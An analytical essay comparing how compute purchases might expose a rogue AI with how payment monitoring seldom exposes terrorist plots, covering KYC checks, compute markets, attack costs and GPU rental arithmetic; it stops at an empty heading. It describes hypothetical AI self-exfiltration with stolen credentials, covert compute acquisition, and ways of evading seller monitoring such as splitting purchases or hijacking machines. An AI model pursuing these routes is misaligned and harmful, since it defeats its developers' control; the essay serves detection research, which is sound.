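# Payments for computing power as a sign of a rogue AI, compared with terrorist financing

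## The argument and the terms it needs

Counter-terrorist financing is the branch of financial regulation meant to keep money from terrorist groups and to find them through their payments. Banks do most of the daily work. The work is hard partly because a plot needs so little money. Three-quarters of attacks in Europe have cost less than $10,000 each, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Terrorist Money Trail*.

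Some AI policy researchers study a different danger, an AI system that runs outside anyone's control. An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Storing the file is cheap, but the model can act only while specialised chips are computing with it, so somebody has to supply those chips for every hour the system operates. If the AI has to pay for them, its payments might reveal it in a way that a terrorist's purchases do not. That depends on how people buy computing power, what banks and sellers can see of the purchase, and how easily an AI could get machines without paying for them openly.

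The field's word for computing power is "compute". The term covers computing power used to train or run a model, and people usually count it in chips or in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Most AI models run on GPUs, a type of chip that Nvidia and others first built for computer graphics. Nvidia's H100 is a common example.

### What kind of AI the argument concerns

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of its developer and operator. "Pursues" describes the system's behavior, whether or not the system has intentions in the human sense. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) also leaves that question open when it describes such a system as a threat actor.

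Researchers often discuss rogue AI under the wider heading of "loss of control", much of which has nothing to do with payments. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial loss of control, in which an advanced AI works to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, in which people come to depend too heavily on AI systems or cannot keep up with their speed. Payment records would not reveal the accidental kind. They also would not reveal one of the two cases that Bollinger and colleagues work through, in which a defence ministry installs an AI to run its supply chains and the AI gradually departs from what the ministry's commanders want. The ministry pays for the machines throughout, so there is no unexplained buyer to find.

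Their other case fits the argument better. A model inside an AI company's research systems obtains extra compute through requests that look legitimate. It then uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside cloud machines. Later it pays for more machines from cryptocurrency accounts, using rewards it earned by reporting software flaws. For a while, then, the AI has extra compute without having made any payments.

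Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start instead with money. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, they consider AI systems that could pay for their own operation and expansion. A diagram of the cycle, with illustrative sums, shows an agent that earns $5 from an online job such as designing a poster, pays $0.75 in running costs, and launches another copy of itself through the cloud. Compute is both the system's main expense and its means of growth. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) likewise treats the ability to acquire resources, including compute, as a key component of self-replication.

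In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they could not check their methods for detecting rogue AI against real incidents, because none had been confirmed. They added that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities their first case requires. The evidence on terrorist financing comes from decades of court records and investigations, while the evidence on rogue AI comes from scenarios, tests and the known workings of the compute market.

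### What a bank sees

Financial monitoring begins before the first payment with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a seller, whether or not the law requires it, verifies who a customer is and who stands behind them. For a person, a bank checks a name, an address and an identity document. For a company, it must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who own or control the company. In the United States these duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, which the USA PATRIOT Act amended after the attacks of September 2001. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), the law also requires banks to assess the risk that each customer poses, examine riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts for as long as they stay open, and report suspicious activity to the government.

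In transaction monitoring, software typically compares each payment with a set of rules and with the customer's past behaviour. For instance, a sudden run of transfers abroad from a quiet account raises an alert. Bank staff review the alerts, many of which have an innocent explanation. If a transaction still looks criminal, the bank files a suspicious activity report, which in the United States goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a part of the Treasury. Investigators may or may not pursue the report, and the money has often moved by the time they read it.

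All of this relies on the payment trail, the record that banks, card networks or blockchains keep of who paid whom, how much and when. A bank generally cannot see what the buyer did with the purchase. On September 10, 2001, Mohamed Atta withdrew cash from an ATM in Maine, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the transaction looked routine on the security footage. The next morning he flew an airliner into the World Trade Center. Once investigators knew whose withdrawal it was, they could trace the money to accounts that a senior operative ran in the United Arab Emirates.

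When a customer buys computing power, the bank statement shows a cloud company's name and a monthly total. The entry would be the same whether the customer had trained a program to read X-rays or run forty copies of an escaped AI.

The seller knows more, because its usage records show which machines an account used, for how long and with what pattern of load. Sellers keep these records for billing and for managing their equipment. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware, and that this is probably enough to distinguish some kinds of work, such as training a large model and running one, without opening the customer's code or data. But each seller records only its own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) names this as the main weakness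 of cloud billing records as a monitoring tool, since nobody adds them up across providers and they leave out computers that a firm keeps on its own premises.

KYC rules also assume a human account holder, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that buy and sell, points out. The survey raises the question of who the customer is when software controls the account. A rogue AI with an account in a real person's name might formally pass the check while defeating its purpose.

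### How compute is bought

Most organisations that use a lot of AI compute rent at least some of it, because building a data centre requires a large upfront investment and firms that already run big ones can operate chips more cheaply than a newcomer could. The term "compute seller" covers any firm that rents out or sells AI computing power. These firms differ considerably in size and in how closely they deal with their customers.

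The simplest way to rent computing power is by the hour. A customer opens an account, enters a payment card, chooses a type of machine and starts it, and is charged until they switch it off. The largest cloud companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out machines this way, as do neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out GPUs. At the lower end of the market, online marketplaces match people who have idle GPUs with people who want to use them for a few hours.

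Customers with larger or steadier needs sign a reserved contract. They commit to a number of chips for months or years, usually at a lower hourly rate. The large clouds and the neoclouds both offer these contracts. For detection, the main difference from hourly rental is that the seller often knows at signing how much compute the customer means to use. An hourly customer can grow from one machine to several hundred without announcing a plan.

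A buyer can also purchase servers from a manufacturer or distributor and place them in someone else's data centre, which is called colocation. The data centre supplies space, electricity, cooling and a network connection for a monthly fee. The payment trail is therefore one large purchase followed by regular payments that resemble rent. The usage record is thin because the manufacturer cannot observe the server after delivery, and the data centre can measure how much power it draws and how much data it sends but has no ordinary means of looking inside. An AI that used colocation would need people to sign for the equipment and install it.

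Hosting falls between rental and ownership. A hosting company owns the server and leases the whole machine to one customer, who decides what runs on it. The price is often a flat monthly fee, so the company has less commercial reason to measure how heavily the customer uses the machine.

Any of these firms may deal with a reseller, a firm that buys computing capacity or hosting from one provider and sells it to other customers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, report that draft US rules on identifying cloud customers also covered resellers. This makes sense because, when a customer buys through a reseller, the provider's usage record carries the reseller's account name, and the final customer's bank shows a payment to the reseller.

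An AI might buy access to a model instead of renting GPUs. Companies that run large models sell this access over the internet and charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Bollinger and colleagues note that an agent which gets its reasoning from such a service can operate from a consumer laptop. The agent then pays for compute indirectly, and the model company is the firm best placed to notice the spending.

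### The five premises

The argument that compute spending could reveal a rogue AI, where payments so seldom reveal a terrorist plot, runs as follows.

1. Terrorist attacks are cheap and the purchases behind them are ordinary, so the payment trail rarely gives a plot away in advance.
2. A rogue AI must spend heavily on compute, and must go on spending for as long as it runs.
3. That spending is recognisable: something in the payment trail or the usage record sets it apart from the spending of a start-up, a university laboratory or any other legitimate customer.
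4. The spending passes through few sellers, who can see it and refuse it.
5. The ways round those sellers are limited. Resellers and front companies (registered companies that hide who is really buying), cryptocurrency, stolen accounts and hijacked machines either leave traces of their own or supply too little compute to matter.

If all five are true, the compute market is a chokepoint, meaning that most buyers must go through a few firms that can see and refuse them. Monitoring that market would then work better for finding a rogue AI than monitoring bank accounts does for finding a terrorist cell, and the firm that found the AI could also switch off the machines it was running on.

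Premise 1 supplies the comparison with terrorist financing, and the case for watching compute sellers could hold without it. The other four premises depend on one another. Without heavy spending, there is little to look for. If the spending is heavy but looks like everyone else's, nobody has reason to single it out. A recognisable pattern helps only if a firm that can act on it sees it. If premise 5 is false, the method still catches an AI that pays openly under its own account, though a capable AI would presumably avoid doing so.

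Parts of the argument come from existing work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large installations are detectable, owners can exclude users from physical chips, computing power is easy to measure, and few firms make the chips. Premises 3 and 4 apply this reasoning about governing AI companies to finding an AI that has escaped from one. Egan and Heim do the same in a footnote. They imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute, and suggest that checks on customers should confirm that whoever gains access is a legitimate legal entity. Bollinger and colleagues also raise the doubt behind premise 5, warning against assuming that a rogue AI would pay through legitimate channels.

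However, most of this literature is about training the largest models. Egan and Heim leave aside the compute needed to run a finished model, which a rogue AI would need most. A claim about who can train the most advanced systems may not apply to an AI that is only trying to keep itself running.

Each premise can hold at one scale and fail at another. A single copy of a modest model on one rented machine might cost so little that premise 2 is false. Its bill could pass for that of a student's project, many small sellers could serve it, and one stolen account might keep it running. The premises about heavy spending and few sellers look more plausible for a fleet of copies on several thousand GPUs. Even premise 1 has exceptions, since the attacks of September 2001 cost close to half a million dollars. The conclusion follows only if all the premises are true at the same scale and a rogue AI would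 be dangerous at that scale.

An operator can also partly control how large it appears. When US law required banks to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting theirs into smaller ones, which is known as structuring. Egan and Heim warn that compute buyers could do the same by dividing a project into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. A fleet that rents from forty sellers can look like a small customer to each of them.

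## How little terrorist attacks cost, and what their purchases revealed

The first premise claims that terrorist attacks are cheap and that the purchases behind them are ordinary. There is good evidence that attacks are cheap, at least in Europe. Most of the purchases are ordinary too, but the chemicals in homemade bombs are an important exception. Buying these chemicals is also the closest thing in terrorism to buying compute, because the seller is often a specialist who may notice who is buying.

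### What European plots cost

The most detailed figures come from *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), a study from the government-run Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). Oftedal examined 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. From a list of 123 plots, she kept only the best documented, those with known perpetrators, an identified target and solid evidence such as bomb materials. She then searched court documents and press reports for what each cell earned, transferred and bought.

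Her estimates cover everything a cell spent on its attack, including travel, training, weapons, vehicles and rent for places where it stored or built bombs, but not food and lodging. When the authorities broke up a plot, she counted only the money already spent, and she acknowledges that the full cost would have been higher.

| Estimated cost of the plot | Number of plots |
|---|---|
| Nothing spent before the plot ended | 3 |
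| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100–1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000–10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000–20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| No estimate possible | 2 |

Thirty of the 40 plots cost less than $10,000. This is probably where the Council on Foreign Relations got its figure of three-quarters, although it refers to attacks, and many of these plots were never carried out. Three of the thirty ended before the cell had spent anything. If we exclude those three and the two plots that Oftedal could not price, 27 of the remaining 35 cost less than $10,000, or 77%. The unfinished plots are harder to correct for because nobody knows what else those cells would have bought.

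Most cells raised at least some of their own money. In 58% of cases, at least some of the money came from members' wages, welfare payments or savings. Theft and robbery contributed in 28% of cases, as did illegal trade in goods such as drugs and forged documents. About a quarter of the cells received money from an international network such as al-Qaida, though in some of these cases Oftedal inferred the funding from other signs of support.

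The 19 cells that apparently received no outside money matter most for detection, because a transfer from a known terrorist is one of the few things about a plot that a bank might recognise. These cells carried out their plans in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for cells with outside support. Oftedal thinks the lack of a link to known terrorists is part of the reason, but these cells were also smaller and tried simpler attacks. Their share rose from zero in 1994–2001 to 61% in 2008–2013, although the numbers in each period are small.

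Oftedal concludes that in one of her case studies, none of the plotters' financial activity was inherently suspicious. In June 2007 a junior doctor and an engineer left two car bombs in London, which failed to explode, and the next day drove a car into the terminal at Glasgow airport. Oftedal puts the cost at around £7,000–8,000 ($14,000–16,000), which makes this one of the more expensive plots in her sample. The money came mainly from the doctor's salary and savings. The two men bought five used cars from five different sellers for £3,450 in total, rented a house, and collected their materials in more than 20 visits to shops in various cities, paying mostly in cash.

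### Before and after the FFI sample

After the attacks of September 2001, governments designed much of their financial monitoring to detect large transfers. Those attacks cost about $500,000, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, no attack since has cost nearly as much.

The Madrid train bombings of March 2004 killed 191 people and wounded about 1,800. A UN monitoring team estimated their cost at $10,000, Oftedal puts it above $20,000, and the Council on Foreign Relations puts it below $50,000. These estimates vary too much to be treated as precise, but even the highest is about a tenth of the cost of the September 2001 attacks. The bombers got their explosives by trading drugs for material that petty criminals had stolen from a mine, so there was no payment for a bank to see.

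Many later attackers have worked alone or in very small groups. *A New Normal* (Reimer and Redhead, 2021), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, reviewed 106 such cases in Europe between January 2015 and November 2020 and drew on interviews with police, officials, researchers and bank staff. The main weapon was a knife or other blade in 40% of cases, a homemade bomb in 20%, a vehicle in 12% and a firearm in 12%. Money again came from wages, loans, state benefits and petty crime. The man who killed 86 people by driving a lorry into a crowd in Nice in July 2016 had sold his car for €3,000, which paid for a gun and the hire of the lorry.

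Reimer and Redhead nonetheless reject the common assumption that cheap attacks leave no financial trace. Some attackers' accounts showed a burst of unusual activity shortly before the attack. The Nice attacker made several large cash withdrawals and was overdrawn within days of the attack. Amedy Coulibaly, who carried out shootings in and around Paris in January 2015, applied for several loans in a short period and used fraudulent documents to obtain one of €6,000. Others sent money abroad.

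These patterns may help investigators who already have a suspect, but they are much less useful for finding one, because the researchers found them by working backwards from known attackers. Many other people empty an account or apply for several loans at once, usually because they are short of money. Reimer and Redhead also report that few of the firms required to watch for terrorist financing examine transactions closely enough to notice such patterns.

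Little had changed by 2025. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, received contributions from more than 80 jurisdictions for its latest review of the risks. In the summary, FATF (2025) reports that self-financed cells play a larger role and that lone individuals, who raise small sums from lawful sources and petty crime, are a growing threat. It also notes that the financial preparations for attacks with racial, ethnic or political motives are small and hard to see. FATF found that 69% of the jurisdictions it and its partners had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing, so some of the financial trails that investigators miss may be detectable.

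Payments sometimes help to stop a plot. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, large transactions disguised as earthquake relief helped alert investigators to a 2006 British plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic with liquid explosives. Oftedal lists several European cases, including this one, in which a US Treasury programme that tracks international bank transfers helped prevent or investigate terrorism. In each case, the programme had cross-border transfers to work with. The premise that payments *rarely* reveal a plot still seems right.

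### What an organisation costs

All these figures leave out the cost of building and running an organisation that can mount attacks. The Washington Institute, a US think tank on Middle East policy, raises this objection about al-Qaida's 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which the UN team had estimated cost $50,000. Al-Qaida members had begun discussing an attack in Nairobi in 1993, and over the following years the group set up businesses there, rented two houses, bribed border officials and trained its East African recruits in camps abroad. One operative spent $6,000 on explosives training alone. The group also used satellite phones that, by the Institute's account, cost $80,000 each, more than the UN's estimate for the whole operation.

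Other estimates also suggest that attacks are a small part of what terrorist organisations spend. The CIA believed that al-Qaida needed about $30 million a year before September 2001. Researchers whose work Oftedal reviews sometimes estimate that attacks account for only about a tenth of an organisation's budget.

An organisation that spends millions over many years leaves investigators far more evidence than a cell that spends $5,000 in a month, and freezing the organisation's money may prevent attacks that nobody has yet detected. Lack of money constrains even cheap plots. In almost a third of her cases, Oftedal found explicit references to a cell or its members being short of money.

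But the organisation's spending supports everything it does, so investigators who find the money cannot tell from it which attack is coming, or where. The cells Oftedal studied also benefited from training camps and propaganda that larger networks had paid for, and that money never passed through the cells' own accounts. Money for upkeep does not always go through a bank, either. The Islamic State taxed the people under its control and sold oil, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that freezing bank accounts had only a limited effect on it.

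The premise therefore holds for individual plots, but much less well for the organisations behind some of them. An AI would need compute for as long as it ran, so its bills would resemble an organisation's running costs more than the price of a bomb. Comparing those bills with a $10,000 plot exaggerates the contrast. It is fairer to compare them with the running costs of a group like al-Qaida, which governments have had some success in tracing.

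### Bomb ingredients as a distinctive purchase

Oftedal describes terrorists' financial activities as remarkably ordinary, but makes an exception for weapons and bomb ingredients. Many of the ingredients, which regulators call explosives precursors, have legitimate uses in cleaning, farming or laboratory work. A seller of such a chemical knows what the customer ordered, how much, where it is going and often what the customer says it is for, but the buyer's bank sees none of this.

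The European Union relies on sellers to report suspicious purchases. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the public from buying certain explosives precursors above set concentrations, unless their country runs a licensing system. It also requires sellers to report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. A transaction may be suspicious if, for example, the customer cannot give a plausible use for the product, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on an odd method of payment. The reporting duty also covers attempted purchases, and it applies to online marketplaces as well as shops.

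Including online marketplaces closed an obvious gap. The brothers behind the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017 opened an Amazon account under a false name and used it to buy one of the bomb's main ingredients. Later that year, the man who left a bomb on a London underground train paid for part of his chemical order with an Amazon voucher he had won as a school prize. A bank can learn almost nothing about a purchase from a card payment to Amazon, and even less when the buyer uses a voucher.

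Reimer and Redhead suggest that the European Commission go further and consider voluntary or compulsory reporting schemes for shops that sell other high-risk goods, and limits on cash payments for a few items, such as ornamental blades and chemicals used in bombs.

A buyer of bomb chemicals, like a buyer of compute, can avoid notice by dividing an order among many sellers. A cell that planned to bomb a Christmas market in Strasbourg in 2000 bought its chemicals in small amounts from 48 pharmacies across Germany, so no single pharmacist had much reason to be suspicious.

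### The Aldawsari order

Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, was gathering materials for a bomb. In December 2010 he bought two concentrated acids without difficulty. At the end of January 2011 he ordered a third chemical, phenol, from Carolina Biological Supply in North Carolina. The order was worth $435, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012). College chemistry classes use phenol routinely, and Aldawsari had come to the United States to study chemical engineering, so a bank would have had little reason to question the payment.

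The delivery address exposed Aldawsari. He had asked the supplier to send the phenol to a shipping service where he could collect it, but the supplier delivered such orders only to businesses, according to ASIS International's *Tripping Up Terrorists* (2012). The supplier did not notice the problem until a day after shipping the order, its chief executive said in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI charges Saudi in alleged terrorism plot* (2011). The freight company was also suspicious, and it sent the package back and called the police.

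On February 1 the supplier reported the order to the FBI. According to the trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012), Aldawsari then falsely told the supplier that he was associated with a university and wanted the chemical for personal research off campus. When the questions continued, he cancelled the order and placed another with a different company. If the first supplier had refused the sale and told no one, Aldawsari might have obtained the phenol elsewhere.

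CBS News reported that there was no indication US authorities had known of Khalid Aldawsari's plans before the two companies contacted them. FBI agents put him under surveillance, searched his apartment twice and found the acids and equipment. They arrested him on February 23, about three weeks after the companies' report. A jury convicted him in June 2012 of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and he received a life sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in *USA v. Khalid Aldawsari* (Judge Davis, 2014), noting evidence that he had acquired nearly all the chemicals he needed.

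This case is probably the best argument for relying on sellers, but it also shows how uneven their attention can be. The sales of the two acids had gone through, and only an awkward delivery request exposed the third purchase. A more careful buyer with a business address might have received all three.

### The Breivik list

On July 22, 2011, Anders Breivik killed 77 people with a bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then a shooting at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. Norway's security service, PST, had received his name months earlier because of a small purchase of chemicals from Poland.

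The Finance Ministry later described what happened in a written answer to a committee of Norway's parliament. Norwegian customs had joined Global Shield, an international programme for tracking chemicals that can be used in homemade bombs. Customs officers searched the currency register, which records payments into and out of the country, for transactions between Norwegian customers and a Polish company that sold chemicals on the programme's list. Breivik was one of those customers. On December 3, 2010, customs sent the customers' names to PST, which saw no reason to look further.

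Press accounts differ on when PST received the information. In ABC7's *Norway killer was flagged by anti-terror operation*, a customs official says it was in March 2011, but PST's own evaluation also refers to a report of December 3. According to ABC7, PST said the purchase was legal and gave it too little to justify an investigation.

According to Berglund (2011), the head of PST told the Justice Ministry that following up Global Shield tips about private imports of chemicals had not been a priority. The service's spokesman conceded that PST could use such information for up to four months without showing why it was relevant. Counted from December 3, that period would have ended in early April, well before the attack, so an investigator would have needed to find something else by then to justify keeping the name on file. Views and News from Norway (2012) reports that the official commission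 on the attacks concluded in 2012 that many lives could have been saved if, among other things, intelligence staff had paid more attention to tips.

The FBI had stronger grounds to act than PST did. Aldawsari's supplier reported a single man whose order broke its delivery rules, and he then gave a false account of himself. PST received a list of people who had lawfully bought something from a particular company, and nothing on it distinguished Breivik from the others. A service that investigated every such name in depth would spend most of its time on innocent customers. A brief check on each might still have been feasible, though it might not have exposed him.

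The Norwegian case also partly contradicts the idea that sellers notice suspicious purchases and banks do not, because customs found Breivik in a record of payments. The officers already knew what the Polish company sold, so they could infer something about everyone who had paid it. Similarly, a bank looking for purchases of compute could learn more from a payment to a neocloud than from a payment to Amazon, which might be for almost anything.

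Even a good report is useful only if someone has time to investigate it. *Texas Resident Arrested on Charge of Attempted Use of Weapon* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2011), which announced Aldawsari's arrest, quotes the US attorney describing almost round-the-clock work by hundreds of agents, analysts and prosecutors. All of that work followed from a $435 order, and no agency could respond on that scale to more than a few reports at a time. If compute sellers began reporting unexplained customers, the agency receiving the reports would have to decide which to investigate, probably with no more information at first than PST had.

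## What an AI acting on its own would have to spend on computing power

The cost of keeping a rogue AI running depends mainly on how many GPUs it needs and the rental price of each. Public prices and the published sizes of some large models allow a rough estimate. The estimate supports premise 2, that a rogue AI must spend heavily and keep spending, if the AI multiplies or trains new models. The premise is much weaker if the AI only keeps a few copies of itself running.

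### Rental prices in 2026

Nvidia's H100 chip rented for close to $3 an hour in August 2026, up from just under $2 in January, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data reported in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal (*算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, 2026). The newer and faster B200 cost $5.50–5.80 an hour, up from just under $5.

*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two hourly prices for renting an H100 in mid-October. An index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. An AI that rented machines through a website without negotiating would probably pay closer to the advertised rate.

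Reports differ on how much prices rose over the year. Asianet Newsable gives increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. It cites a blog post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from a company called Ornn. A Russian-language article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), cites the same firm and data but gives 54% for the H100, 111% for the B200, 143% for the H200 and 9% for the older A100. Andreessen Horowitz also compared current rents with what they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years, and found them 9% to 143% higher. Those are the lowest and highest figures in the Russian article, so its author may have mistaken one comparison for the other.

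In its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that the H100 price fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.84 in October 2025, and was still $2.80 in March 2026. Over those last few months, however, the typical range for a one-year contract rose from $1.45–1.95 to $2.00–2.70. The index gives more weight to the largest clouds than to neoclouds and marketplaces, which may explain why its January figure of $2.82 is so far above Silicon Data's.

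SemiAnalysis also lists on-demand (hourly) H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. During such a shortage, an AI that wanted several hundred GPUs at short notice might have to sign a contract even if it could afford to pay by the hour.

The calculations below assume that renting an H100 costs $3 an hour. Individual sellers' prices vary much more than the indexes do. *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026), a guide from the GPU rental company GMI Cloud, gives a range of $2 to $10. At $2 an hour, every total would be a third lower.

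### How many GPUs one copy needs

The numbers that make up a model are called parameters. To run the model at a useful speed, the GPUs need to hold all of them in their own memory, so memory usually sets the minimum number of chips:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

The bytes per parameter depend on how precisely the operator stores each number. At 8 bits a parameter takes one byte, and at 4 bits it takes half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. Working memory holds the text the model is processing and the software that runs the model. It grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations the model handles at once.

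The figures here are for a model with 1 trillion parameters. This size is an assumption, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used a model of this size, Kimi K2.6, as its example of the most capable open model (one that anyone can download) in an analysis of computing demand. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB. An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for everything else. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 1,000 GB, and the model needs two servers, with 16 GPUs and 1,280 GB between them.

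Real installations suggest that these numbers are close to the minimum. Moonshot AI, the model's developer, gives 16 GPUs as the smallest unit for the 8-bit version in its *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*. But that figure is for H200 or H20 chips, which have more memory than an H100, so 16 H100s would be a tighter fit.

Model files can also be larger than the simple multiplication predicts. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which should take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each, but Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, says the file is about 1,561 GB. If a 1-trillion-parameter model exceeded its predicted size by the same proportion, it would take up about 557 GB and leave only about 83 GB free on an eight-GPU server. The model would still run, but it could handle fewer or shorter conversations.

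Twenty H100s have enough memory to hold the Kimi K3 file, but Spheron reports that the smallest H100 setup documented by SGLang, a widely used program for running models, has 32. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s in July 2026 for $64 an hour. The model was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started. An AI that had already rented a cluster and copied its files there could therefore start another copy of itself quickly.

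### The bill at four scales

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so one H100 at $3 an hour costs $2,160 a month. The table shows what it would cost at that price to run one copy of the 1-trillion-parameter model at each precision, to run a fleet of 750 GPUs, and to train a new model as large as any publicly known.

| What the AI is doing | H100s | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running one copy at 4 bits | 8 | 8 × 720 hours × $3 | $17,280 a month |
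| Running one copy at 8 bits | 16 | 16 × 720 hours × $3 | $34,560 a month |
| Running a fleet | 750 | 750 × 720 hours × $3 | $1.62 million a month |
| Training a frontier model | About 160,000 for 90 days | 347 million GPU-hours × $3 | About $1 billion in total |

The fleet could hold 93 copies at 4 bits or 46 at 8 bits. These totals are for continuous rental without a discount and exclude storage and network charges. A large customer with a long contract would pay less. In October 2026 a provider in eastern China quoted 84,000 yuan a month for each eight-GPU H100 server on a five-year contract, according to the price agency Shanghai Metals Market (*H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*). At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $12,000, compared with $17,280 in the table.

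Matching the largest known training run would cost the AI about $1.04 billion, at $3 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI lists that run as the one for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so this estimate assumes that the AI gets 40% of that peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the run would take 1.25 × 10¹² GPU-seconds, or about 347 million GPU-hours. To finish in 90 days, the AI would need about 160,000 H100s working together.

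The billion-dollar figure applies only to a rogue AI that tries to build a successor from scratch at the scale of the leading companies, which it might not need to do. The cost is proportional to the number of operations, so under the same assumptions a training run one-thousandth as large would cost about $1 million. Adjusting an existing model could cost far less than that.

One running copy of a model could also support many agents, because a server can handle many conversations at once and each could be a separate agent with its own task. Epoch AI estimates, in a report summarised in *The finances of AI*, that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if they used efficient open models. The $17,280 a month might therefore pay for a sizeable group of agents, as long as their conversations fit in the memory left over.

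### Compared with the cost of terrorism

Renting an eight-GPU server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. After about 17 days, the total passes $10,000, which is more than most of the European plots in Oftedal's study cost. The $500,000 that paid for the attacks of September 2001 would rent about 230 H100s for a month, enough to run 28 copies of the model at 4 bits.

A fairer comparison is with al-Qaida's running costs before September 2001, which the CIA estimated at about $30 million a year. At $3 an hour per GPU, that would pay for about 1,140 H100s all year, enough to run roughly 140 copies of the AI at 4-bit precision. The fleet of 750 GPUs would cost about $19.7 million a year, so even a rogue AI with dozens of copies could spend less than al-Qaida did.

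Compute is therefore expensive compared with a terrorist plot, but whether the expense helps with detection depends on the scale. Very few buyers could afford to train a frontier model. A fleet of 750 GPUs costs a seven-figure sum every month, which an AI would find hard to raise without attracting attention. Many small businesses could afford one or two servers. Premise 2 holds for training and rapid growth, but not for the survival of a few copies.

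How much that exception matters depends on what a few copies could do. If a rogue AI needed thousands of GPUs to cause serious harm, it would have to spend heavily first, and that spending might reveal it before it did the harm. If it could break into other companies' computers from a single server, it could then run on those machines at the companies' expense, and its own spending might never become large.

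### A bill that keeps coming

A terrorist cell can pay for everything it needs before an attack and then stop spending. Noticing the purchases after the attack helps only with the investigation. An AI on rented machines has to pay every month, so noticing even the tenth payment is useful, because the AI is still running and the seller can switch it off.

Repeated checks are more likely to catch a problem than a single check, even when each one is poor. If a seller or bank has a probability *p* of noticing something wrong in any one month, the probability that it notices at least once in *n* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 5% chance each month, this probability is 46% after one year and 71% after two. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a compute seller would recognise a rogue AI.

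The formula also assumes that each month's check is independent of the last, which is probably too optimistic. A monitoring system that finds nothing odd about an account in March will usually find nothing in April if the account behaves the same way. A long record of bills paid on time may even make a customer look safer. Repeated checks help most when something changes, such as when the account grows, a payment fails, or the AI moves to another seller and has to pass a new customer check.

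Long contracts, which often last several years according to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*, give sellers fewer occasions to examine their customers. SemiAnalysis' contract prices are based on the customer paying 25% in advance for terms of three months or more. A seller might examine a customer carefully before signing such a contract, then have little commercial reason to do so again as long as the payments arrive.

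The AI also needs an income. At $24 an hour, one copy must earn $576 a day to cover its server. In an example from Qu and colleagues, an agent earned $5 for designing a poster. At that rate, a copy would have to sell about 115 posters a day. Better-paid work would require fewer customers, but any regular income involves payments that somebody could notice. A terrorist cell that lives on its members' wages doesn't have the same need to explain where its money comes from. An AI that started with a large sum, either stolen or given to it by a human supporter, could avoid the problem until the money ran out.

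An AI does not have to run all the time, however. It could store its files, rent a server by the hour when it had something to do, and shut the server down afterwards. Two hours a day on eight H100s would cost $1,440 a month, less than a tenth of the cost of running them continuously. The AI would get less done and would have to find an available server each time, which the shortage of early 2026 would have made difficult. It would also need a small program or a human helper to restart it. An AI waiting for a better opportunity might accept those limits.

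### Smaller models and cheaper work

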